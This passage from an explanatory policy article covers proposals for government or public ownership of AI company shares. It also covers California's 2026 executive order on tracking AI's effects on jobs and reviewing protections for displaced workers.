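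Public ownership of shares in AI companies has some support in the Trump administration. Munis reports that President Trump has proposed a direct government stake, but the White House hasn't said how large it would be or what it would pay for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, which Anthropic also wants to expand. Children can't normally draw on the accounts before they turn 18, so Bessent's version wouldn't help a parent who lost her job this year.

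California has acted first, but only to gather information. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving the state's employment department 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on jobs, according to Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI’s Impact* (2026). The dashboard is to use unemployment insurance data, which leaves out most freelancers and graduates who have never had a job.

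The order also gave California's labour agency 180 days to recommend changes to the state's law on advance notice of mass layoffs and to review the safety net for displaced workers. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* lists severance, company shares, training and service opportunities for the long-term unemployed among the subjects. It also mentions Work Share, a state programme that tops up employees' pay when their employer cuts their hours to avoid layoffs. Both deadlines had passed by the end of November. The order creates no payments, and a programme like the AI Dividend would need money from the state legislature.
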